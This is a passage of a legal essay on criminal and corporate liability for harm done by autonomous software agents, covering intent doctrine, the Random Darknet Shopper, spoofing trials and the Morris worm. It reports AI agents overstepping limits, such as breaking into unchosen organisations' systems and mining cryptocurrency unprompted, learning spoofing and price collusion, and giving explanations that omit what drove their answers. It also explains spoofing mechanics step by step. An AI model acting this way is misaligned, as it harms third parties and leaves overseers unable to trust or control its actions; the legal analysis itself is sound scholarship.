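# Criminal intent, corporate knowledge and liability for harm done by autonomous software agents

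## How criminal law assigns blame, and why autonomous agents are hard for it

Most serious offences have two parts: a prohibited act or result, and a guilty state of mind in whoever brought it about. No court treats a computer program as having a guilty mind, so when a program does something that would be a crime if a person did it, prosecutors ask whether any of the people or companies involved had one. These are mainly the developer (the company that built or trained the program) and the operator (whoever set it running on a task). A guilty mind is hardest to find when the program is an autonomous agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts on outside systems without anyone approving each step.

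One early case is the Random Darknet Shopper, a shopping bot that the Swiss duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik (Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo) wrote in 2014 as an art project. Each week the bot had $100 in Bitcoin to buy one random item from Agora, a dark web marketplace, and have it posted to Switzerland, where the artists showed the purchases at the Kunst Halle in St. Gallen (Next Nature, 2015). One week it bought ten ecstasy pills. On 12 January 2015, the day after the show closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the pills, the other purchases and the bot.

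Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case. The artists got everything back except the pills, which the authorities had tested and destroyed (Gorton, 2015, *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*). According to the artists' account of the order, reproduced in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019), the prosecutor found that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable means of sparking public debate and that the public interest in the questions the work raised outweighed a small risk to third parties. The case ended on grounds of artistic freedom, so nobody ruled on whose crime the purchase was. Smoljo told the Guardian that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code", but a prosecutor would also have to prove a guilty state of mind.

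### Act, state of mind and cause

The half that Smoljo conceded is the actus reus, the conduct and results that a crime requires. The other half is the mens rea, the state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962, covers both. It isn't law anywhere, but many US states have drawn on it. The extracts in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* define an "act" as a bodily movement and require guilt to rest on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. They define a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. A program fits none of these definitions, so a prosecutor can rely only on human acts, such as writing the code, typing the instruction or starting the run.

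Possession also counts as an act under the Code, if the possessor knowingly received the thing or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. Under that rule, the Shopper's random choice hardly matters. The artists wrote online that the pills had arrived, described the packaging, and put the pills on display. Weisskopf told Vice that "we never possessed the drugs", on the grounds that nobody had found them in anyone's pocket, but the Code doesn't require that. (Swiss law governed the real case.) A charge based on the purchase would be harder to establish, because the bot chose what to buy.

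Under the Code, the required state of mind applies separately to each material element of the offence, whether conduct, surrounding circumstances or result. An operator might know that an agent is buying chemicals but not that one of them is a controlled drug. If the offence requires knowledge of both facts, the operator is not guilty of it.

The act and the state of mind must also coincide, which lawyers call concurrence. This is rarely a problem when someone throws a stone, but an agent may run for days after a person's last input. Suppose an operator starts an agent in good faith on Monday and learns on Thursday that it has been destroying strangers' files. The operator didn't know this on Monday, so the prosecutor needs a new act on Thursday, such as renewing the agent's passwords, or a failure to shut it down despite a legal duty to do so.

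Where the offence includes a result, the defendant must have caused it. The Code's causation rule, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* prints in full, first requires that the result would not have happened without the conduct (the but-for test). Almost any harm by an agent meets this test for both its developer and its operator, so the test narrows liability very little. If the actual result was outside what the defendant intended or contemplated (or, for recklessness, outside the risk the defendant was aware of), it generally counts only if the sole difference is who was harmed, or if it is the same kind of harm and is not "too remote or accidental".

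Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives an example outside those limits. Hackers set an AI to drain a currency fund, and it unforeseeably knocks out an electrical grid. The hackers are plainly responsible for the theft, but not for the blackout under ordinary causation rules. Some offences avoid this problem by requiring no state of mind as to the further harm. The classic example is felony murder, under which a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder. Abbott and Sarch suggest a similar new offence for harm that follows from a criminal use of AI. It would not reach an operator whose aims were lawful, because it would still require an initial crime.

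### The four levels of culpability

The Code recognises four states of mind. This section illustrates the differences with a single example, in which an agent assigned to free up space on a storage system shared by several firms deletes another firm's records.

| Level | Test, where the element is a result | The operator of the storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants the other firm's records gone and tells the agent to wipe them |
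| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Only wants the space, but has read the agent's plan and seen the records on the deletion list |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | Has watched the agent delete files outside its own folder in tests, and runs it on the live system anyway |
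| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not, a gross deviation from reasonable care | Never opened the test logs, which recorded the same deletions |

Proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. When an offence names no state of mind, the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness by default, so negligence is not enough. This matters a lot for software because the last two operators in the table differ in whether they looked at the logs. The one who looked can be guilty of an offence of reckless damage, but the one who didn't is guilty only if the legislature has made negligent damage a crime, which it often has not.

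Knowledge is also hard to apply to agents, because they do not behave the same way on every run. If an agent damages outside files in 2 per cent of runs, nobody starting a single run is practically certain of damage. Over a thousand independent runs, however, the chance of at least one damaging run is 1 − 0.98^1000, so damage is practically certain. On the usual view, the operator of the thousand runs has probably still not caused the damage knowingly. A contractor on a very large building project may be nearly sure that some accident will happen, but prosecutors do not normally treat that as knowingly injuring the worker who is hurt. Recklessness fits better. It depends partly on whether the risk was justified, given what the runs were for, how bad the damage was likely to be, and how easily the operator could have prevented it.

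### Acting through something that does not know

People sometimes commit crimes through others who do not know what they are doing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the old English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she handed it to their child, and the child died. The court convicted the husband of murder. Under this doctrine, called innocent agency, the law treats the person behind the scenes as the one who committed the crime, and the unknowing intermediary is not guilty. In the American version, as summarised in *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, the defendant must have the state of mind that the offence requires and must cause the "innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act.

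Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, applied the idea to software under the name "perpetration via another". The fit is loose because a program is not a "person" in the Code's sense, but this makes little difference. Abbott and Sarch point out that if the program is merely a tool, the prosecutor can charge its user directly, as with someone who commits battery by throwing a rock. Under either approach, someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account has committed theft.

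Both routes require the person behind the program to intend the prohibited act, or at least to know that it will happen. Abbott and Sarch use a variation on the Shopper to show where this fails. A careful team builds an agent to buy class materials for new Harvard students. The agent learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web, has it shipped to student housing, and students die. The programmers started the agent, which is an act and a but-for cause of the deaths. But none of them meant it to buy anything dangerous or knew that it would, whereas the husband with the apple meant to poison someone. The agent chose the unlawful step itself and nobody behind it had a guilty mind, so innocent agency does not apply.

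### When the defendant is a company

Developers and many operators are companies, which have no minds of their own either. The law usually deals with this through attribution, which treats one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. The United States and England differ on whose state of mind counts as the company's.

Under the American rule of respondeat superior, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their job and at least partly for its benefit. Even a junior employee's offence can be enough. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Railroad managers had paid a sugar shipper illegal rebates on published freight rates, and the statute treated an employee's acts as the company's own. The railroad objected that a fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning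 that companies were already liable in civil law for what their agents did on the job, and that much commercial crime would go unpunished if only individuals could be guilty.

English law was much narrower for a long time. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced packs had run out, because its manager had failed to check the shelves. The statute gave Tesco a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the branch manager was another person, because only the few people at the top who represented the company's "directing mind and will" counted as the company itself. This rule, known as the identification rule, made large companies hard to convict, since the people at the top seldom do the act in question.

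Parliament has loosened the rule twice. From 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company liable when a senior manager committed one of a list of economic crimes, such as fraud or bribery. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that provision on 29 June 2026 and extended the test to every criminal offence. The senior manager must be acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to another firm, Withers, a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about how the whole or a substantial part of the business runs, or who actually manages it, whatever their title. The old identification rule remains available as an alternative. Having reasonable procedures is not a defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026), and a company can be liable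 even where it was the victim of its own manager's crime (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026).

Suppose a junior engineer releases an agent knowing that it will break into customers' accounts, and does so partly to win business for the employer. In the United States the company is guilty of the engineer's crime too, but in England it is guilty only if someone senior also committed an offence. If the culprit is the head of the product division, the company is probably guilty in both countries, and English prosecutors would not have to show that the company stood to gain. But both rules require a human being who has committed an offence, so neither makes the company guilty if the engineer and the division head were both honestly unaware of what the agent would do.

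### Three situations, and whether the last one is a gap

Agents cause harm in three different situations, and much of the disagreement about them comes from running the three together.

Sometimes the agent does what its operator wanted. Krook cites Chinese hackers identified by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. They got Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. The people who directed the software have no defence in the fact that it did most of the work. The difficulty is proving what they intended, as in the spoofing trials, where prosecutors had to use a trading program's design to show its owner's intent.

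Sometimes the agent does something its operator did not want but did foresee. Lagioia and Sartor discuss a version of the Shopper case that comes close to this. They suppose that the artists did not want to buy drugs, but point out that they set no limits on the goods the bot could buy or the sites it could visit, in a place where an unlawful purchase was highly probable. The real bot also bought fake designer goods and a set of fire-brigade master keys, so the ecstasy can hardly have surprised the artists. They are likely to be liable if the offence requires only recklessness, but may not be if it requires intent.

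Sometimes no identifiable person wanted or foresaw the harmful step. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Krook also reports that an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training, without any instruction to do so in its task prompts. *'Hard AI crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) describes a hypothetical trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts to prevent this. The 2026 intrusions by AI agents under test have made assigning blame in such cases a practical problem.

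Many scholars say that this last situation leaves a gap: someone has suffered what is in substance a crime, but nobody is criminally responsible, though someone may have to pay compensation. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and treats the software's autonomy alone as putting enough distance between the human and the act to rule out the required state of mind.

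That last claim is too strong, because an operator who knows that an agent tends to break into things and runs it anyway is reckless, however independently the agent works. Abbott and Sarch accept that the gap exists but think that almost all AI crimes will trace back to people. Where a harm was foreseeable, someone usually either saw the risk and went ahead or should have seen it, and criminal law has offences for both. The remaining gap is narrower and includes cases where no one was careless. For example, two expert programmers might each write sound code for a self-driving car, but the two pieces might interact so that the car steers at people in striped shirts. In other cases, there might be too many contributors, or each one's carelessness might be too slight, for a prosecution to make sense. In 2019 Abbott and Sarch saw no evidence that such cases were common.

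A careless human can usually be found, but that person may not be guilty of the crime in question. Carelessness can support a manslaughter charge after a death but not a fraud charge, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. The gap in liability is therefore wider for some offences than for others, and for those that require intent, it can exist even when everyone agrees that a human was badly at fault.

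The gap also depends on what people knew at the time, and that is changing. Krook clears the developer in the pyramid scheme because it did not foresee the misbehaviour. That was easier to assume before developers began testing their agents for such misbehaviour and publishing the results. The Alibaba episode is known because the company's own researchers reported it. After such a report, a similar incident looks more like recklessness, but it is much less clear how similar the two incidents must be to support a prosecution. Almost any developer now knows that its agent might do something unlawful somewhere. Abbott and Sarch warn that a crime of building systems that foreseeably pose some risk of some serious harm would have covered most early internet developers. A charge would have a far better basis if the developer knew that the same agent, with the same permissions, had already got into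 other people's systems.

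## Spoofing prosecutions: proving intent from a program's design

US prosecutors have already had to prove a trader's state of mind from the design of a trading program, in cases of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone fills them, to mislead other traders. Each program did what a person had asked for, so none was an autonomous agent. But the trials show what evidence of intent a court will accept when software places the orders, and how much of that evidence depends on someone having given instructions.

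### How a spoof makes money

A futures exchange keeps an order book, which shows how many contracts traders want to buy (bids) and sell (offers) at each price. Traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange can see the total at each of the ten best prices on each side, but usually cannot pick out individual orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020). They often consider these totals when deciding how to trade.

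Here is an invented book for an oil contract. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a one-cent move is worth $10 per contract.

| Price per barrel | Contracts wanted (bids) | Contracts for sale (offers) |
|---|---|---|
| $50.03 | | 60 |
| $50.02 | | 45 |
| $50.01 | | 30 |
| $50.00 | 30 | |
| $49.99 | 45 | |
| $49.98 | 60 | |

A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply bids for 10 contracts at $49.99, just below the best bid. The spoofer then offers 400 contracts at prices from $50.03 down to $50.01, without intending to sell any. The order book now shows 535 contracts for sale and bids for only 145. This suggests that the price is about to fall, so some traders or their programs withdraw their bids, and someone in a hurry to sell accepts $49.99. The spoofer now has the 10 contracts and immediately cancels the offers to sell 400.

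Once the order book has recovered, the spoofer reverses the process by offering the 10 contracts at $50.02 and bidding for 400 at prices just below the market. After selling the 10 to someone who expects the price to rise, the spoofer cancels the bids.

The profit is three cents a barrel, or $300. One cent came from the seller, who could have sold at $50.00 a moment earlier, and one from the buyer, who could have paid $50.01. The third cent is the ordinary gap between the best bid and the best offer, which any patient trader may lawfully earn.

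The large orders are risky for the spoofer. If someone accepted all 400 offers, the spoofer would have sold about $20 million of oil by accident, and each one-cent rise in the oil price would cost $4,000, more than the profit from a dozen cycles. So a spoofing program has to keep its large orders visible without letting them trade, and prosecutors can look for the code that does this.

### What the statute requires

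Congress banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The provision, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), covers any conduct on a regulated exchange that is spoofing, "is of the character of" spoofing or "is commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A separate section makes a knowing violation a crime.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets and brings civil cases, published its reading of the ban three years later in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Under that reading, spoofing requires some degree of intent "beyond recklessness". A single order placed with that intent is enough, even if the trader did not mean to manipulate the price. A trader is not automatically cleared because part of the order was filled. But cancelling an order in good faith,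 as part of a real attempt to trade, is not a violation.

The preceding clause of the statute is broader. It prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period, when an exchange works out its settlement price. An operator who knows that an agent may well disrupt the close and runs it anyway can violate that clause. The CFTC reads the spoofing clause as not covering an operator who merely knows that an agent may well spoof, though a different charge based on recklessness might apply.

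### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. Judge Ripple (2017) described one round of copper trading in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, his opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Coscia offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders below that offer at rising prices until the five sold. He then bid for five contracts one tick lower (a tick is the smallest price step), offered to sell 184 contracts above that bid, bought his five and cancelled his other orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated this process tens of thousands of times, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

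Nobody disputed that he had cancelled nearly all the large orders. The jury had to decide whether he already intended to cancel them when he placed them. Prosecutors relied partly on statistics:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his own small orders |
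| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other market participants |

A low fill rate proves little by itself, because traders cancel orders for many reasons. The gap between the fill rates of Coscia's large and small orders is better evidence. He placed both kinds in the same market within the same second, so neither general caution nor a sudden price change easily explains why one kind traded hundreds of times as often as the other. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate, and that Coscia was the only person in the period under review with two. The figures on duration are evidence against the suggestion that all fast traders behave like this. The last row shows that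 his average displayed order was about sixteen times the size of his average trade, so other traders saw far more interest from him than he acted on. On the Intercontinental Exchange, he accounted for 96 per cent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures over two months.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, gave the jury evidence of what Coscia intended. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "[l]ike a decoy" and to "pump" the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also said that he had designed the large orders to avoid being filled. The programs cancelled them after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when part of a large order was filled, or when the small order on the other side was completely filled.

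Under those rules, the program would never try to complete a large order. It cancelled the large order when the timer ran out, or when the small order traded and the large one was no longer needed. If another trader started to accept the large order, the program cancelled the rest, although a real buyer or seller would have wanted it to trade. In a deposition, the CFTC asked Coscia why the programs protected the large orders from trading but not the small ones. He replied that "[t]hat's just how it was programmed". Later, at trial, he said that less risk was common sense and that he should have explained himself better.

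Coscia also argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. It put "spoofing" in quotation marks, he said, as if the industry had a settled definition, but there was none. He added that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. Ripple rejected both points because the statute defined the term in a parenthesis and its intent requirement limited whom prosecutors could charge. In any case, Ripple held, Coscia had commissioned orders designed to be cancelled if they were at risk of trading. This clearly fell within the ban, so he could not complain about how the statute might apply to others.

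Cancelling an order is therefore not a crime in itself. Ripple gave two examples of lawful orders that may never trade. A stop-loss order sells only if the price reaches a set level, and a fill-or-kill order cancels itself unless the whole quantity trades at once. In both cases the trader wants the trade if the condition is met. Coscia's program, by contrast, cancelled his large orders when they began to trade.

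Coscia's lawyers said that this only distinguished intending to fill orders under some conditions from intending to cancel them under some conditions. The court answered that Coscia had intended to cancel the large orders every time. That answer is persuasive for his programs because their rules covered every outcome. A program with only the timer would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary fast trading, so prosecutors would rely more on the statistics and on testimony like Park's.

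The court affirmed Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud, and his sentence of 36 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Coscia had argued that his orders could not be fraudulent because anyone could have traded against them and some people did. The court considered it enough that he had created a false impression of supply and demand. It applied the same reasoning in August 2025 when it ruled against three former JPMorgan traders in *United States v. Smith*, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. Prosecutors who add a fraud charge must still prove intent, because fraud requires it too.

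### United States v. Thakkar

Prosecutors did not charge Park, but they charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built a tool for the London trader Navinder Sarao. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted to at least $12.8 million in illicit gains between 2009 and 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. His trading allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes.

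Sarao's tool had a "Back-of-Book" function that kept his orders near the back of the exchange's queue. The exchange fills orders at the same price first come, first served, and moves an order to the back if its owner increases its size. Whenever enough new orders had joined behind Sarao's, the function cut his order by one contract and raised it again, say from 300 to 299 and back to 300. It also cancelled the whole order as soon as any part of it was filled. Sarao could therefore show the market 300 contracts near the best price with little risk of trading them.

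The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) quotes Sarao's emails about this function. He asked for an order to disappear at the first fill, "whether that clip is a 1 lot or 100 lot". He also wanted the function to ignore small new orders, because constant one-contract changes had "started to look a little strange". The contract Thakkar drew up in January 2012 recorded that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on certain orders, meaning he did not want them to trade.

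A grand jury charged Thakkar in February 2018 with one count of conspiracy and two counts of spoofing over trading on two days in 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. The spoofing counts alleged that he aided and abetted the offense, since he had placed no orders himself. He was the first non-trader the department had prosecuted over spoofing.

Sarao testified for the government when the trial opened in April 2019. He said he was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to see what the program was for. But according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), he admitted that the two had never agreed to spoof, that he did not think they were colluding in a crime, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders and whether to use the function. Conspiracy requires an agreement, so the judge acquitted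 Thakkar of that charge in the middle of the trial.

The judge let the aiding and abetting counts go to the jury, although he called the government's case on them "thin". He had also refused to let the jurors convict on the basis of willful blindness, meaning that Thakkar had deliberately avoided confirming what he thought highly probable (Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* discusses both rulings). The jury deadlocked with ten of twelve favouring acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial on 9 April. Two weeks later, the government asked the judge to dismiss the indictment, and he did (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

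### What a toolmaker knows and wants

The design was about as incriminating as Coscia's. Cancelling after a partial fill could have a lawful purpose. Thakkar's lawyers argued that some exchanges did not provide a fill-and-kill order and that customers might want to build their own. It is much harder to explain why someone who wanted to trade would pay for software that kept sending the order to the back of the queue. But these features are evidence of what Sarao wanted. To convict Thakkar, the jury had to draw a further conclusion about a man who had neither chosen nor used them.

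It is not entirely clear what that conclusion had to be. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full extent and character, intends to bring it about. The Court expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. Thakkar's lawyers compared him to a cellphone salesman whose customer turns out to be a drug dealer. That comparison is too generous because the program, unlike a phone, was made to one buyer's specification, and Sarao had explained in detail how his orders should behave. The better argument for the defence was that Thakkar had no stake in the spoofing, since he charged a fixed fee of about $24,000 and took no share of the trading profits.

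Some of the other evidence could support either side. Thakkar reserved the right to resell the program, which may show that he was happy to profit from spoofing or that he thought he had built an ordinary product. In March 2012 he joined a CFTC working group that discussed spoofing among other practices, which is good evidence that he understood spoofing by then. But he had delivered the first version of the program the previous November. Edge kept modifying it until at least May 2012, so a prosecutor could point to the work done after he joined the group.

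The treatment of Thakkar is also difficult to reconcile with that of Park, Coscia's programmer, who was the government's witness. The Thakkar prosecutors said that Park had not known that Coscia intended any wrongdoing. Yet Coscia had told Park that the orders were decoys, and the quoted messages from Sarao to Thakkar contain nothing as blunt.

The CFTC did better in its civil case against Edge, which agreed in September 2020 to an order finding that it had built the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof with it. Edge gave up its $24,200 fee, paid a $48,400 penalty and accepted a two-year ban on programming for these markets. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) presented this as a "case of first impression" establishing that companies can be civilly liable for such help. I would not put it so strongly, since Edge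 neither admitted nor denied the findings and no court tested them at trial.

 

A settlement ended the CFTC's claims against Thakkar himself with prejudice, which means the agency cannot bring them again (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*).

A company that sells a general trading agent to thousands of customers would know far less about any one customer's plans than Thakkar knew about Sarao's. Ten of twelve jurors would not convict Thakkar on those emails, so a developer is unlikely to be guilty of aiding and abetting merely because its product can be used to spoof.

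### Topkins: an agreement first, then the code

Price-fixing is easier for prosecutors to prove when people have made a deal before anyone writes software. David Topkins's company sold posters through Amazon Marketplace. In 2013 he and some competing sellers discussed and agreed on prices for particular posters. Topkins then developed a pricing algorithm to carry out the agreement, according to CMS's *Price-fixing on Amazon Marketplace targeted by US antitrust enforcers*. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* announced in April 2015 that he would plead guilty to one felony count and had agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

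The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so the crime was the agreement between the sellers. Prosecutors did not need to infer Topkins's intent from his code, and could have charged him even if he had changed every price by hand. Coscia had no agreement with anyone, so prosecutors had to rely much more on the design of his program to prove intent.

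### When nobody gives the instruction

A trading program can learn to spoof from a profit goal alone. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated market and trained a second program to recognise its order patterns. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a simple agent that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only reward, and it learned spoofing as its best available strategy. When Byrd used the recogniser to lower the agent's reward for spoofing, the agent stopped and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing. This was a simulation in which other traders reacted to the order book, so it doesn't show how often a live agent would learn to spoof.

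The best-known experiment on collusion is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms sold similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every round, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices based only on the previous round's prices, and learned from the profit it made. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a single monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competition.

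The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. Human cartels punish cheating in much the same way, but no one had designed these programs to do so.

More recent work studies financial markets and language models. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated learning programs that traded on private information about an asset's value. The programs traded less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept profits high. In some markets, a threat of punishment sustained this restraint, as in the pricing experiment. In noisier markets there was no such threat. Aggressive trading had done badly by chance when the programs tried it, so they wrongly learned to avoid it. The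 profits looked collusive in both cases, so high profits alone do not show which process produced them.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave a similar pricing task to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected the prices, which were higher when the agents were told not to undermine profitability than when they were told that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. The agents also kept written plans between rounds, and the researchers found that the aim of avoiding price wars helped explain the high prices.

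### Which evidence would be left

If a firm ran an agent like Byrd's on a real exchange and it spoofed, the exchange's records would be as good as they were against Coscia. Prosecutors could use them to show the fill rates, the order durations and the gap between large and small orders. The comparison with other traders might weaken over time, however, because the defendant's figures would no longer stand out if several firms' agents learned the same behavior.

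No witness could testify, as Park did, to being asked for a decoy, because nobody asked for one. The jury would also have no cancellation rules to read, like the three in Coscia's programs, because a trained agent's behaviour is usually determined by a large set of numbers. Investigators could test the agent instead, if the firm had kept a copy of the version that traded. They could run it on thousands of artificial order books, let its large orders begin to trade in some of them, and count how often it then cancelled the rest. If it nearly always did, its behaviour would match the most damaging rule in Coscia's programs. Even so, the firm's managers might be telling the truth if they said that this was just how the program worked.

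The test would show what the agent does, but not what anyone at the firm intended. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, observes that stock manipulation by algorithm is hard to prosecute "unless there is a guilty human pulling the strings". Diamantis had earlier proposed inferring a culpable state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether a person or an algorithm produced it. This approach would require a definition of intent that fits software and a rule that attributes the software's intent to the company.

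Without such a rule, prosecutors would have to look for human intent in how people trained and supervised the agent. A reward for profit proves almost nothing, because every trading firm wants profit, but later decisions could prove much more. For example, engineers might receive a test report showing that the agent cancels 99 per cent of its large orders and makes its money from small orders on the other side. If they add a penalty for this behaviour, profits fall, and a manager has the penalty removed, the manager has chosen spoofing almost as clearly as Coscia did. Prosecutors could then use the records of the training runs in place of Park's testimony.

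The harder case is a firm that reads the same report and leaves the agent running. Its managers know that the agent will cancel almost every large order, and a prosecutor would argue that they intend what they knowingly cause. The managers would reply that they wanted profit and had no plan for any particular order. The court in *Coscia* referred to a specific intent to cancel at the time of each order, which helps the defence, but Coscia had asked for the cancellations, so the court had no reason to decide whether knowledge alone is enough. If the managers never read the report, they may have been reckless or negligent, but in the CFTC's view neither is enough for spoofing.

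A firm that expects its logs to become evidence has a reason not to keep them, unless a regulator requires it to. An agent built on a language model may leave written reasons for each order, but these can be misleading. Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints towards particular answers in their questions and found that models often followed the hints but never mentioned them in their explanations. If managers saw a plan that read "place a large order to push the price down, then cancel" and did nothing, it would be powerful evidence against them, whereas an innocent-sounding plan would be much weaker evidence in their favour.

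In a spoofing case, the agent has placed and cancelled the orders, and the missing element is somebody's intent. Even complete logs might not help in a price-fixing case, because the prohibited conduct includes an agreement between competitors, and two programs that learn to match each other's prices may never make one. Diamantis noted in 2021 that antitrust law had yet to see a case of purely algorithmic collusion. California has since created criminal penalties for using or distributing shared pricing algorithms, according to Pillsbury's *California Toughens Penalties Cartwright Act Violations*. Those penalties could reach competitors who use the same pricing tool, but two firms that each trained their own program, as in the Calvano experiment, would not obviously be sharing an algorithm.

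## Unauthorised access by software: the Morris worm and the AI agents of 2026

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030. Like the spoofing ban, it requires intent, but chiefly to get into a computer. Under some parts of the Act, a person who meant to get in is guilty even if the damage that followed was an accident. The leading case on this point concerns the Morris worm, a program that spread out of its author's control in 1988. Lawyers returned to the case in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that nobody had chosen as targets.

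### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to show how weak the security of computer networks was. The facts are set out in *United States v. Morris* (1991), an opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so he made it hard to detect and gave it little work to do on each machine. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Administrators could have blocked it by setting their machines to always report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

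Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy far more often than he had expected, and copies piled up until computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

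### How the court read "intentionally"

The provision then in force punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or keeps legitimate users out, causing others losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole sentence, so prosecutors had to prove that he meant to keep users out. That would have been a strong defence, because he had designed the worm not to interfere with people's use of their computers.

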